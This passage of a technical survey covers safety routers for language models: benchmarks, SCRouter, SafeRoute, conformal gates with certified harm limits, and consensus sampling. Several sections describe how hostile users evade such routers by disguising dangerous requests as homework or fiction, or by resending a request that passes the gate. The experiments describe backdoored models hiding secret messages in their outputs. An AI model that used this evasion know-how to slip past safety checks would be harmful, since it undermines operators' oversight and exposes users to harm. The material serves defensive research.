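| | Demand: resisting pressure | Demand: spotting disguised requests | Model A, abilities 2.0 and 0.0 | Model B, abilities 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
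| Insistent request | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0, or 88% safe | 0.8, or 69% safe |
| Disguised request | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4, or 60% safe | 1.6, or 83% safe |

The router picks A for the insistent request and B for the disguised one. Each request's general difficulty would lower both models' totals equally, so it cannot affect the choice. In practice, the skills are learned in training and may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. The assessor described earlier has the same form, with the model's profile as the list of abilities.

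### How little the method matters

For correct answers, the choice among these methods makes surprisingly little difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, gave several routers the same pool of 20 small models and the same 15 sets of questions. Four of the routers finished within two points of each other:

| Router | How it chooses | Trained parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
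| GraphRouter | Neural network on a graph of requests and models | 0.1 million | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | Matches a vector for the request with one for each model | 12 million | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | Retrained language model | 14 billion | 71.9% |
| Avengers | Sorts requests into 64 clusters and uses the best model for each | No neural network | 71.9% |

Choosing at random scored 48.8% and the oracle 91.6%. A fifth router, RouterDC, scored only 61.3%, so the choice of router can still matter. Replacing the seven-billion-parameter text encoder with a 23-million-parameter one lowered the scores of EmbedLLM and Avengers by less than a point each and GraphRouter's by about two points.

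This is probably because all four learn much the same thing. A rule that uses the best model for each set of questions, chosen in hindsight, scores 73.1%, just above all of them. The routers seem to recognize questions about mathematics or programming and send them to a model that is good at that subject, as the lookup by task type did. They do much worse on questions that few models answer correctly. On the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, Avengers chose a model that answered correctly 24.6% of the time and EmbedLLM 23.2%.

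*The Routing Plateau* compares more methods, 21 in all, on five benchmarks and reports the same pattern. The top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 points, and nearest neighbors came at or near the top on every benchmark. On one benchmark, some pairs of leading routers chose different models for as many as 70% of requests, but each router gained about as many correct answers from these disagreements as it lost. All the leading routers used the strongest models too often on hard requests, where the models that succeeded were more evenly spread across the pool.

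The study also uses a measure that suits routing better than AUROC. Among pairs of models where only one answered a request correctly, it is the fraction in which the router ranked that model higher. Guessing scores 0.5. On a benchmark of nine models, nearest neighbors scored 0.665 and eleven other routers scored between 0.637 and 0.667. These figures overstate how well the routers tell requests apart, because a router that ranked the models in the same order for every request, best first, would also beat 0.5.

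Eight routers gained only 1.24 points on average from thirteen times as many labeled requests and a larger, retrained encoder, and they remained 13 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbors matched their average with the extra data and larger encoder but no retraining. The paper concludes that routers probably need evidence from the models themselves, such as partial replies.

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve complete routers, including commercial ones, on 8,400 questions. None came first on every measure, and all fell short of the oracle. Most had about the same accuracy and cost as the strongest model in their own pool, which suggests that they sent most requests to that model. The routers had different pools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the routing method. Rewording the questions and adding typing errors often made several routers, including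 commercial ones, switch to a different model, which a hostile user could exploit in a safety router.

None of these three studies measured harm. But if the same holds for harm, an operator should start with a simple selector and put the effort saved into better verdicts.

### Shrinking the predictions

How far a router should trust its predictions may matter more than how it makes them. A prediction for one request is noisy, while a model's average over hundreds of requests is fairly stable. Bhatti and Vaddina combine the two:

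s = λp(x) + (1 − λ)p̄,

where p(x) is the predicted chance of harm on this request, p̄ is the model's average predicted harm and λ is a number from 0 to 1. The router picks the model with the lowest s. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each prediction toward an average. At λ = 1 the router relies entirely on the predictions for the request, and at λ = 0 it ignores the request and always uses the same model.

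Suppose the predictions for a request are 10% for A and 6% for B, but A is the safer model on average:

| | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm on this request | 0.10 | 0.06 | |
| Average predicted harm | 0.04 | 0.09 | |
| Score with λ = 1 | 0.100 | 0.060 | B |
| Score with λ = 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.084 | A |

B is ahead by 0.04 on this request and behind by 0.05 on average. The router therefore picks B only if 0.04λ is greater than 0.05(1 − λ), which means λ must be above 5/9, or about 0.56. With a smaller λ, the router switches away from the model with the better record only on stronger evidence. A smaller λ also reduces the problem with taking a minimum. In the example of 44 equally risky models, λ = 0.2 cuts the typical error from 3 points to 0.6, and the lowest score falls about 1.3 points below the truth instead of 6.6.

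To measure the benefit of shrinkage, Bhatti and Vaddina gave routers artificial predictions of controlled accuracy. With a pool of two HELM models and new categories of request, a router needed an AUROC of 0.786 to match the deployable baseline without shrinkage and 0.631 with it. With all 44 models, shrinkage lowered the requirement from the 0.684 mentioned earlier to 0.617. The word-count predictors averaged 0.651, which in both pools is too low without shrinkage but high enough with it. A real router using those predictors might still not beat the baseline, because real predictors may make different errors from artificial ones.

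An operator has to choose λ by trying several values on training data. Bhatti and Vaddina did this with whole categories held out, so that the router was tested on new kinds of request. The tuned value was λ = 0, at which the router ignores the request, in every test with pools of three, five and 44 models. With two models, it was 0.2 in one of five tests and 0 in the rest. With random splits, where the test categories also appeared in training, the tuned router used more than one model in 59% to 100% of pools.

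At λ = 0, a router sends every request to the model with the lowest average *predicted* harm. This can differ from the deployable baseline, which is the model with the lowest *measured* harm. In the pool of 44, the two matched in only three of five tests, although the predicted and measured rankings were almost the same. An operator also needs to choose λ without the test data. Bhatti and Vaddina found that a router appeared to win at every pool size when they tuned its λ on the test set.

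### SCRouter: separate scores for usefulness and security

All the selectors so far predict one score for each model. SCRouter, which Zhang and colleagues built along with SCRouterBench, predicts usefulness and security separately. Its options are the benchmark's 144 combinations of model and output limit, and it chooses among them in these steps:

1. A text encoder turns the request into a vector.
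2. A logistic regression estimates w, the probability that this is a security request rather than an ordinary one.
3. For each option, a length predictor estimates how likely the reply is to finish within the limit and how many tokens it will use.
4. Two item-response models, each with several abilities for every language model, predict the option's usefulness, Q_U, and its security, Q_S.
5. SCRouter picks the option with the highest value of

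(1 − μ)[(1 − w)Q_U + wQ_S] − μC,

where C is the expected cost and μ is a number from 0 to 1 that the operator sets. No language model in the pool runs until the choice is final, and training requires only the models' replies and token counts, so the method works with black-box access.

The output limit enters through the length predictor. It treats the logarithm of the length a reply needs as normally distributed. If the predicted median is 300 tokens and the spread is 0.5, a limit of 500 tokens gives an 85% chance of finishing. The predicted length depends on the limit too, since a model writes less when the prompt tells it to be brief. Each of the two quality scores is then

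Q = πF + (1 − π)T,

where π is the chance of finishing, F is the predicted quality of a finished reply and T that of a truncated one. An unfinished answer to an ordinary question is rarely useful, but an unfinished reply to a dangerous request is often still safe. In training, a truncated reply shows only that the model needed more tokens than it had, which is the problem SATzilla's designers faced with runs that hit the time limit.

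The usefulness model learns only from ordinary requests and the security model only from security requests, so no request needs both kinds of label. The weight w then determines which score counts. Suppose there are two options, and cost is no concern:

| | Strong model, 4,000 tokens | Cautious model, 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted usefulness | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Predicted security | 0.50 | 0.90 |
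| Blend for an ordinary request (w = 0.1) | **0.77** | 0.45 |
| Blend for a dangerous request (w = 0.9) | 0.53 | **0.85** |
| Blend for a dangerous request that looks ordinary (w = 0.2) | **0.74** | 0.50 |

In the last row, SCRouter sends a dangerous request to the less secure option because w is too low. The blend also counts a security failure as no worse than a useless answer. If the operator counted security five times as heavily, the weight of 0.2 would become 5 × 0.2 / (5 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.56, and SCRouter would choose the cautious model, which would score 0.68 against 0.63. Zhang and colleagues did not test such unequal weights, but an operator who considers harm worse than unhelpfulness would need them.

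The cost term is standard. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and explains it as a way to get the best quality within a budget. The operator raises μ until spending falls to the intended level. A safety router could similarly limit over-refusal by penalizing the predicted chance of a needless refusal and raising the penalty until the over-refusal rate is acceptable.

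### SCRouter's results

Zhang and colleagues scored each router by how much of the gap between random choice and the oracle it recovered, averaged over a range of costs. Zero means no better than choosing at random among options within the same budget, and 100 means as good as the oracle. These are the results for security requests, both from sources in the training data and from sources that no router had seen:

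| Router | Method | Known sources | Unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter | Separate usefulness and security scores | 72.0 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | A neural network for each option | 39.1 | 0.3 |
| CARROT-KNN | Nearest neighbors | 38.8 | 1.2 |
| CARROT-RoBERTa | Text encoder | 32.1 | −5.8 |
| CARROT-Linear | Linear model | 30.4 | −9.1 |
| RADAR (linear rule) | Item response, one ability | 27.4 | 19.9 |
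| MIRT | Item response, several abilities | 17.6 | −15.4 |
| NIRT | Item response with a neural network | 17.1 | −14.3 |

The differences are far larger than in the studies of correct answers, and most of the older routers were at or below random on unseen sources. Nearest neighbors did as well as R2-Router on known sources but lost almost all of its score on unseen ones, although Li had found the method relatively stable under distribution shift. RADAR kept most of its score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its simple model was less able to overfit. Because RADAR uses a single ability scale, it also ranks the options in much the same way for every request, as a router with strong shrinkage would.

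The comparison favors SCRouter in some ways. The older routers predict only a single quality score, and CARROT, MIRT and NIRT can't shorten a reply, even though a short refusal is often the cheapest safe answer. But R2-Router has the same 144 options as SCRouter and still scored 33 points lower on known security requests, so the extra options don't explain SCRouter's lead. The scale also starts from random choice, which is a much weaker baseline than the best fixed model, so a score of 72.0 isn't comparable with the results of the selection competitions and doesn't show whether SCRouter would beat a fixed model.

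SCRouter's own loss on unseen sources comes largely from step 2. Its classifier recognized 99.6% of security requests from known sources but only 74.2% of those from unseen sources, so SCRouter treated about a quarter of the latter as ordinary. It also mistook 13.3% of ordinary requests from unseen sources for security requests, which would tend to get unnecessarily cautious answers. A hostile user can cause the first kind of error on purpose by disguising a dangerous request as homework or fiction.

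To find out which parts of the design matter, the team removed them one at a time and measured the effect on all requests together:

| Version of SCRouter | Known sources | Unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.9 | 48.1 |
| Without the extra output-limit terms | 58.3 | 43.0 |
| Finished and truncated replies not separated | 55.0 | 42.4 |
| The same w for every request | 54.0 | 40.7 |
| Usefulness and security merged into one quality model | 49.9 | 37.3 |

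Merging the two quality models reduced performance the most. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single model mostly fits the usefulness labels, which are more common. On known sources, the merged version was barely ahead of R2-Router, which scored 48.0, so most of SCRouter's advantage there comes from what it predicts. This qualifies the finding that routing methods perform alike, because the earlier comparisons gave every method the same single target to predict.

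The version with the smallest encoder, at 4 million parameters, did best on new sources, which the team tested by holding out each of the 15 training sources in turn. Bhatti and Vaddina had found the opposite when they predicted harm in new categories, so an operator should test several encoder sizes.

### SafeRoute: choosing a safety classifier

A service can also use a router to decide how carefully to check a request or reply. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) routes between two safety classifiers, which are programs that label text as harmful or safe. The small one, Llama-Guard-3-1B, has one billion parameters, and the large one, Llama-Guard-3-8B, has eight billion. The router is meant to use the large classifier only when it would correct a mistake by the small one.

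Choosing the right classifier for each case could improve results considerably. Lee and colleagues measured the possible gain with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a classifier catches every harmful item and raises no false alarms. On one test set, the small classifier scored 0.670 and the large one 0.705. An oracle that used the large classifier only to correct the small one's mistakes scored 0.810, while using the large one for 5.09% of cases. The oracle beat the large classifier because the small one was sometimes right when the large one was wrong.

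In training, a case gets the label 1 if the small classifier is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. Few cases get a 1, so the team had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label. Its F1 score for identifying cases labeled 1 averaged 0.496 over six test sets, compared with 0.347 for a simpler rule that uses the large classifier whenever the small one is uncertain. The simpler rule did better on one of the six. Uncertainty is an imperfect guide because it does not measure whether the large classifier would do better.

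Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from wrong choices:

average loss ≤ oracle's average loss + M√P(wrong choice),

where M measures how much the two classifiers' losses typically differ. The square root makes this a loose limit. Even if the router chooses wrongly in only 1% of cases, the extra loss could be as much as 0.1M, and halving that requires a quarter as many mistakes.

SafeRoute's network reads the numbers in the small classifier's last layer, from which the classifier makes its decision, so black-box access to that classifier is not enough. An operator who runs the small classifier can obtain these numbers because its weights are public, and the models that answer users can remain black boxes. An operator who rented both classifiers and saw only their outputs could not use SafeRoute, but could still use the uncertainty rule if the provider revealed probabilities.

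## Guarantees: certified thresholds and agreement among models

A selector can choose well on average without guaranteeing any limit on harmful replies. An operator might want to promise, for example, that at most one in a thousand requests sent to a certain model will get a harmful reply. Statistical methods can provide such limits for any router if the operator sets aside some judged requests to test it on. An operator can also avoid choosing a model by releasing only outputs that several models were reasonably likely to produce.

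### The conformal gate

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, put such a limit on a router that chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one. Their router, which they call a gate, works like this:

1. A logistic regression turns the request's embedding into a score. A high score means that the cheap model will probably do. Neither model has to run.
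2. The operator takes a calibration set, which is a group of requests that played no part in training and whose outcomes are already on record. For each possible threshold t, a program counts the requests that score at least t, n(t), and the failures among them, k(t).
3. From these two counts it calculates an upper bound on the true failure rate above t.
4. The gate uses the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α, the failure rate the operator will tolerate. If no threshold qualifies, every request goes to the expensive model.

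The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for any sample size. It is the highest failure rate p at which the probability of k or fewer failures in n requests is still at least δ. Uddin and Bauer set δ to 10%. If 300 requests score above the threshold and none fails, p satisfies (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.1, which gives p = 0.76%. The operator can then be 90% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 0.76%.

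The intended guarantee is

P(V > α) ≤ δ,

where V is the true failure rate among the requests that pass the gate, and the probability reflects the luck of which requests ended up in the calibration set. Methods that use held-out cases in this way, without assumptions about the shape of the data, go by the name "conformal". The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the gate. A poor gate only means that few requests pass, or none.

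Uddin and Bauer tested the gate with Mixtral-8x7B as the cheap model and GPT-4 as the expensive one. GPT-4 cost 24.5 times as much per question.

| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated failure rate (α) | 30% | 20% |
| Failure rate if Mixtral answers everything | 35.4% | 21.6% |
| Share of questions that pass the gate | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Failure rate among them | 28.0% | 19.1% |
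| Cost saved, compared with always using GPT-4 | 35% | 87% |

The gate met both limits. The usual practice is to take the lowest threshold that met the limit on a validation set, with no margin for error. On GSM8K this let 59.6% of the questions through, but their failure rate was 31.7%, over the limit. On MMLU it worked about as well as the gate. Each result comes from one random split of the questions, so it is only one draw from a procedure that may fail 10% of the time.

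"Safety" in the title refers to correct answers, not harm. A question counts as unsafe only if Mixtral gets it wrong and GPT-4 gets it right. If both are wrong, the question counts as safe, because using Mixtral loses no correct answer. If the same definition were applied to harm, a request for bomb-making instructions would count as safe whenever both models would supply them. An operator concerned about harm should count a failure whenever the chosen model's reply is harmful, whatever the other model would have done.

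The limit also covers only the requests that pass the gate. Suppose 60% of requests pass, with a harm rate of 0.1%, and the fallback model does harm on 2% of the rest. The whole service then does harm on 0.86% of requests, almost nine times the certified rate. A gate that works well leaves the fallback model with the most dangerous requests, so that model needs its own test on them.

### How selective the gate has to be

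A simple calculation tells an operator whether a limit is within reach. Let π be the share of all requests that are safe for the default model, a the share of safe requests that pass the gate, and b the share of unsafe requests that pass. The failure rate among the requests that pass is

(1 − π)b / ((1 − π)b + πa).

This is at most α exactly when

a / b ≥ C, where C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

Suppose a service has a helpful default model that is safe on 99% of requests, and a gate that passes some requests to it and sends the rest to a more cautious model. If the default may be unsafe on at most 0.1% of the requests it receives, then C = (0.01 × 0.999) / (0.99 × 0.001), or about 10, so the gate has to pass safe requests at a rate at least about ten times that of unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. If the gate passes 5,940 of the safe requests, it can pass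 at most five of the unsafe ones.

Uddin and Bauer calculated C for ten cheap models paired with GPT-4. It ranged from 0.17 for Claude 2 on GSM8K, where almost any gate would suffice, to 10.92 for Code Llama 34B on MMLU, where they consider safe routing essentially impossible. They think a logistic regression usually can't achieve a value above 2. The example of rare harm has a C near the top of the range they found.

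Dangerous requests may be easier to recognize than hard examination questions, though. SCRouter's classifier, which separates security requests from ordinary ones, missed only 0.4% of security requests from known sources. As a gate, it would have a ratio of at least 100 if it passed at least 40% of ordinary requests. On unseen sources, it would pass 86.7% of ordinary requests and 25.8% of security requests, a ratio of only 3.4. The comparison is loose because the classifier sorts requests by type, not by whether a particular model would do harm. But it suggests that the same gate could meet a strict limit on familiar requests and far exceed it on new ones.

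An AUROC gives a rougher answer. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, the study that introduced the gate, prove that when C is above 1, an AUROC of at least

1 − 1/(2C)

is enough, provided that a higher score always means a safer request. For C = 10 this is 0.95. A gate can succeed with much less, because only its highest scores have to be reliable. On GSM8K, the gate's AUROC was 0.578, below the 0.608 that would have made success certain, and it still found a usable threshold.

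### Sample sizes for rare harm

However good the gate is, the operator needs enough data to prove it. With no failures among n requests, the bound is at most α when (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 90% confidence, the requirements are:

| Limit on the harm rate | Requests needed if none fails | If one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,889 |

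All of these requests must score above the threshold. If 60% of requests do, the operator needs about 3,840 judged requests to get 2,302. Uddin and Bauer's calibration set for MMLU had about 2,100 questions, too few to support a limit of 0.1% even if Mixtral had answered every one correctly. The lowest limit that the 393 dangerous requests in HELM could support is 0.58%.

An operator who tests only the minimum sample is also likely to fail to get the certificate, even with a model that is good enough. If the true harm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no failure in 2,302 requests, and so getting the certificate, is only 32%.

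Errors by the judge matter more as the limit gets stricter. A judge that wrongly marks one safe reply in 200 as harmful would report about 12 failures in 2,302 safe replies, and the gate would never qualify. People can recheck the few replies the judge marks as harmful, but harmful replies it misses are a worse problem, because the certificate covers only the harm this judge can detect.

### Choosing the threshold on the same data

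The gate tests many thresholds on one calibration set, and every test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. If ten bad thresholds each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 65% of the time. Tests of neighboring thresholds share most of their data, so the real chance is lower.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that needs no correction for testing many thresholds. It starts at the strictest threshold, lowers it one step at a time, stops at the first one that fails its test, and uses the last one that passed. The search can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

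The gate searches in the opposite direction. It starts at the lowest threshold and continues past every failure until one passes, so each threshold that is too low gets its own chance to pass by luck. *Learn then Test* requires the search to follow a fixed order and stop at the first failure, but Uddin, Khider and Bauer argue that the fixed order is enough to make the search valid. Uddin and Bauer rely on a check that the failure rate nearly always fell as the threshold rose, which doesn't remove the extra chances. An operator can instead search from the top, or choose a threshold on half of the data and test only that one on the other half.

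The original study offers some evidence of how the gate performs in repeated use, though it tested ordinary prediction programs instead of language models. The small model was a small decision tree, and the large one was a collection of 1,500 trees. The study covered 210 combinations of 35 data sets and six definitions of an acceptable error. With α at 20%, the gate let some cases through in 66 combinations and exceeded the limit in eight of them (12%), close to the intended 10%. With α at 10%, it exceeded the limit in seven of 34 (21%), and with α at 5%, in 36%.

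These figures are consistent with the guarantee, which counts a gate that lets nothing through as a success, so the seven failures are only 3% of 210 attempts. But only 34 attempts produced a certificate, and one in five of those certificates was wrong, which is the rate that applies to an operator who has obtained one. Some of the excess is probably noise, since each test set had only about 300 cases. Uddin and colleagues attribute it to strict limits, which leave few calibration cases above the threshold, and limits on harm would usually be stricter still.

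The same study tested a more obvious method, which predicts the size of the error in each case, adds a safety margin, and lets the case through if the total is acceptable. With α at 20%, this method exceeded the limit in 56% of combinations, and a more flexible predictor raised that to 72%. The margin is right for cases in general, but selecting the cases with the lowest predictions favors those whose predictions are low by mistake, as with the 44 equally risky models. Adding a margin to each predicted risk therefore does not certify a router's choice.

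### New requests and hidden subgroups

All of these guarantees require the live and calibration requests to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Hostile users deliberately break this condition. A certificate of 0.1% applies to a particular mixture of requests, and an attacker who finds one disguised request that passes the gate can change that mixture by sending it a thousand times. An operator who knows how the mixture has changed can give some calibration requests more weight, but a new kind of attack has no calibration requests to reweight. Routers already perform worse under distribution shift, and an operator can't tell from the certificate when that is happening.

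Even without any shift, a low average harm rate can hide a much higher rate in one subgroup. Suppose 100,000 requests pass the gate and 100 of them, or 0.1%, get harmful replies. If self-harm requests make up 1% of the total and account for all 100 failures, their harm rate is 10%.

Ideally, a guarantee would hold for every request. Zeng and Jing (2025), in *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing*, prove that this is nearly impossible without further assumptions. Whatever the distribution of requests, the router would have to use the cheap model with probability at most α on almost every request where that model fails, which amounts to knowing in advance where the failures are.

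A guarantee for each group is feasible if the operator defines the groups beforehand and each receives a large enough share of the traffic. In Zeng and Jing's method, every group has its own threshold, and a request that belongs to several groups has to meet the strictest. This requires more data. Suppose the operator wants to certify a 0.1% failure limit for seven groups, with 90% confidence that all seven limits hold. If it divides the 10% error allowance equally, it needs 4,247 requests per group, or nearly 30,000 in total, with no failures among them.

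### Limits that hold on average

A weaker kind of guarantee needs less data. Conformal risk control chooses the threshold so that

(n × average loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest loss possible. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.1% takes 999 requests without a failure instead of 2,302. The saving is possible because the limit applies only to the average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. It gives no separate assurance that the threshold from this particular set is a good one.

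The loss can also measure how severe a harm is. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) used 3,552 public prompts, each with two replies, one that people had rated more helpful and one they had rated safer. GPT-4.1 scored both replies for helpfulness, with instructions to ignore safety. If one reply's score was higher by more than a calibrated margin, the system chose that reply. Otherwise it deferred to a "guardian", which picked the safer one. With 500 prompts for calibration, the average extra severity of the chosen replies stayed within every limit from 0.10 to 0.60, on a scale where the worst reply rates 3. At the same level of harm, the system's replies were also more helpful than those from switching at random between GPT-4.1 and the guardian.

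This is one of the few tests of a certified threshold on harm, and it needs only black-box access. But the guardian was a rule that looked up the human safety ratings, so it never made a mistake. The system also chose between two finished replies, while a router has to choose a model before it sees any replies.

Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, use the same kind of limit for a router that returns a small set of models instead of one:

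1. An existing router scores every model for the request. An imaginary "null" model, which stands for giving no answer, gets a high score when no real model does.
2. The set contains every model whose score is good enough. A looser threshold gives a larger set.
3. On calibration requests, a miss is a set that contains no correct model. If every real model is wrong, the null model counts as the correct one. RACER uses the strictest threshold for which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.
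4. For a new request, the system asks all the real models in the set and combines their answers by voting. If the set contains only the null model, it abstains.

Hao and colleagues tested RACER with seven small models on four sets of questions. With α set to 10%, the share of misses stayed within that limit. The best version answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for the best single model. Most of that gain came from the underlying router, which scored 60.9% without RACER. RACER made up to 58.6% fewer calls than querying all seven models, and its accuracy was up to 4.5 points higher.

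The guarantee would be less useful for harm, because it means only that the set probably contains a safe model, without identifying which one. Voting can solve this for multiple-choice questions, where correct answers match, but free-form replies can't be counted as votes. The guarantee can also hold when the user gets a harmful reply. Suppose every model in the pool would do harm, and the set contains model A and the null model. This counts as a success under RACER because the null model is in the set, but the user still gets A's harmful reply.

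### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid choosing a model. Disagreement among models can serve a router as a warning sign, but here it directly determines whether the user gets an output. The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each request, the algorithm does the following:

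1. It picks one of the k models at random and has it write an output.
2. Every model calculates the probability with which it would have written exactly that output.
3. The algorithm accepts the output with probability

   (mean of the s lowest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities).

4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If one model gives an output a probability of 0.3 and the others give it 0, the two lowest values have a mean of 0, so the algorithm never accepts it. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the two lowest have a mean of 0.15 and all three have a mean of 0.2, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.15/0.2, or 75%. An output from a single bad model is therefore never accepted unless at least one other model could also have produced it.

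The theorem applies to every possible set U of unsafe outputs:

P(output is in U) ≤ R × (average probability of U under the s safest models).

The proof starts with the chance of releasing a particular output in one round, which is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it. The chance of drawing it is the mean of its probabilities under all k models, and multiplying by the chance of accepting it gives the mean of the s lowest probabilities. That is at most the mean over the s safest models. Summing over all outputs in U gives the bound for one round, and running R rounds increases it by at most a factor of R.

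Suppose two of three models produce a certain kind of harm once in 10,000 replies and the third always does. Picking a model at random would produce that harm about a third of the time. With five rounds, consensus sampling produces it at most five times in 10,000. Nobody has to define or recognize the harm, so the method also covers dangers that no judge can detect, such as a security flaw hidden in a long program.

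The bound is much less useful for ordinary dangerous requests. If even the safest models respond harmfully to 20% of them, the bound after five rounds is 100%. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a particular model) than against jailbreaks, because one jailbreak often works on many models.

The algorithm also needs the safe models to overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they have no possible outputs in common. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. That is 59% for five rounds and 12% for twenty, but going from five to twenty also quadruples the limit on harm. The overlap can be far smaller for long replies, since two good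 models rarely choose the same words throughout, and Kalai and colleagues warn that it may shrink exponentially with length. The algorithm is better suited to short answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no.

Kalai and colleagues describe the method as black-box because it doesn't use a model's weights or internal activity. But it requires the probability each model assigns to text that another model wrote, so an operator cannot use it with rented models whose providers hide these probabilities.

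### Experiments, and a version that never abstains

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments. The first used artificial 64-bit strings from three sources, two of them safe and one that hid a secret message in its strings. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones. This matches the theorem, because a safe source often produces a one-bit "secret" by accident but almost never a 16-bit one.

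The second experiment used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, on 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in images that looked normal. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time, while consensus sampling never did. The expected rates in the table follow from the set-up, in which the algorithm accepts an output in half of all rounds.

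| Rounds allowed | Abstentions expected | Abstentions observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 6% | 0% |

This was an easy case. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The hostile source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made the image stand out. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%.

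A follow-up from December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, removes abstention. Its algorithm runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If all rounds fail, it takes the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities and releases the one with the strongest support from the models that rated it most likely. In simulations where fewer than half of the models were unsafe, the two methods compared as follows:

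| | Consensus sampling | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Output from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Output from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No output | 71.8% | 0% |

The follow-up presents this as a large gain in safety because the number of outputs from safe models quadrupled. The number from unsafe models also more than doubled, because the new algorithm always releases something. Among the outputs that users received, the share from safe models rose from 72% to 83%. When the unsafe models worked together, they supplied 32% of outputs, up from 16%. The unsafe models were simulated by altering probabilities, and the study counted which models the outputs came from, not whether the outputs were harmful.

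The theoretical limit also becomes weaker because it gains an extra term, the chance that all R rounds fail times the chance that the final choice is unsafe. This term can be large when outputs are rarely accepted, though the follow-up treats it as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. If the chance of accepting an output is 1% per round, five rounds all fail 95% of the time, and nearly every output comes from the final step, where the original theorem does not apply. An operator who prefers a refusal to a harmful reply would do better to keep abstention.

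## Whether a safety router beats the best fixed model

Instead of using a router, an operator can test every model once and send all requests to the one that did the least harm. A router is worth building only if it beats this policy. Researchers in algorithm selection have long used the same comparison, and Kerschke and colleagues point out that a field's competitions often already identify the best single program. But studies of language models differ in which data they use to choose the fixed model, and the choice of data can change whether the router beats it.

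### What hindsight adds to a baseline

Researchers pick the hindsight baseline using the test answers, which a router doesn't have when it chooses a model. Bhatti and Vaddina note that LLMRouterBench, which compares routers over 20 small models, picks its best single model this way and discloses this.

The advantage can be large even when the models are equally safe. Suppose each model does harm on 20% of requests, independently of the others, and the test has 79 requests. With two models, the lower measured rate will average about 17.5% by chance. With 44 models, the lowest will average about 11%. Every possible router has a true harm rate of 20% here, so with 44 models any router would seem to lose by about 9 points on average.

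Let ĥ_j be model j's harm rate on the test requests, h_j its true rate on requests of that kind, and d the deployable baseline. The advantage of hindsight is

C = ĥ_d − min_j ĥ_j.

It can't be negative, because the minimum is over a set that includes d. Bhatti and Vaddina split its average into two parts:

E[C] = (E[h_d] − min_j h_j) + (min_j h_j − E[min_j ĥ_j]).

The first part is regret, the harm that results from picking the wrong model on the training data. The second is optimism, which is the luck in the example above. For k models, m training requests and n test requests, they prove that

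regret ≤ √(ln k / 2m) + 2Δ and optimism ≤ √(ln k / 2n),

where Δ is the largest difference between any model's true harm rate in training and in the test. If both sets come from the same mixture, Δ is zero and more data shrinks both limits. If the test contains new kinds of request, no amount of training data removes the 2Δ. The limits are loose (for 44 models and 79 test requests, optimism could be as high as 15.5 points), but they indicate when to distrust a hindsight baseline, namely when the pool is large, the test is small or the requests have changed.

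### The test on HELM

Bhatti and Vaddina measured all this on HELM's 393 dangerous requests. They drew 200 random pools each of two, three and five models, and also used the full pool of 44. As in their tests of text features, they grouped the seven categories into five parts and held out one part at a time. The training parts alone determined the deployable baseline, the router's predictors and its shrinkage weight λ. These are the average harm rates on the held-out categories:

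| Models in the pool | Hindsight baseline | Deployable baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

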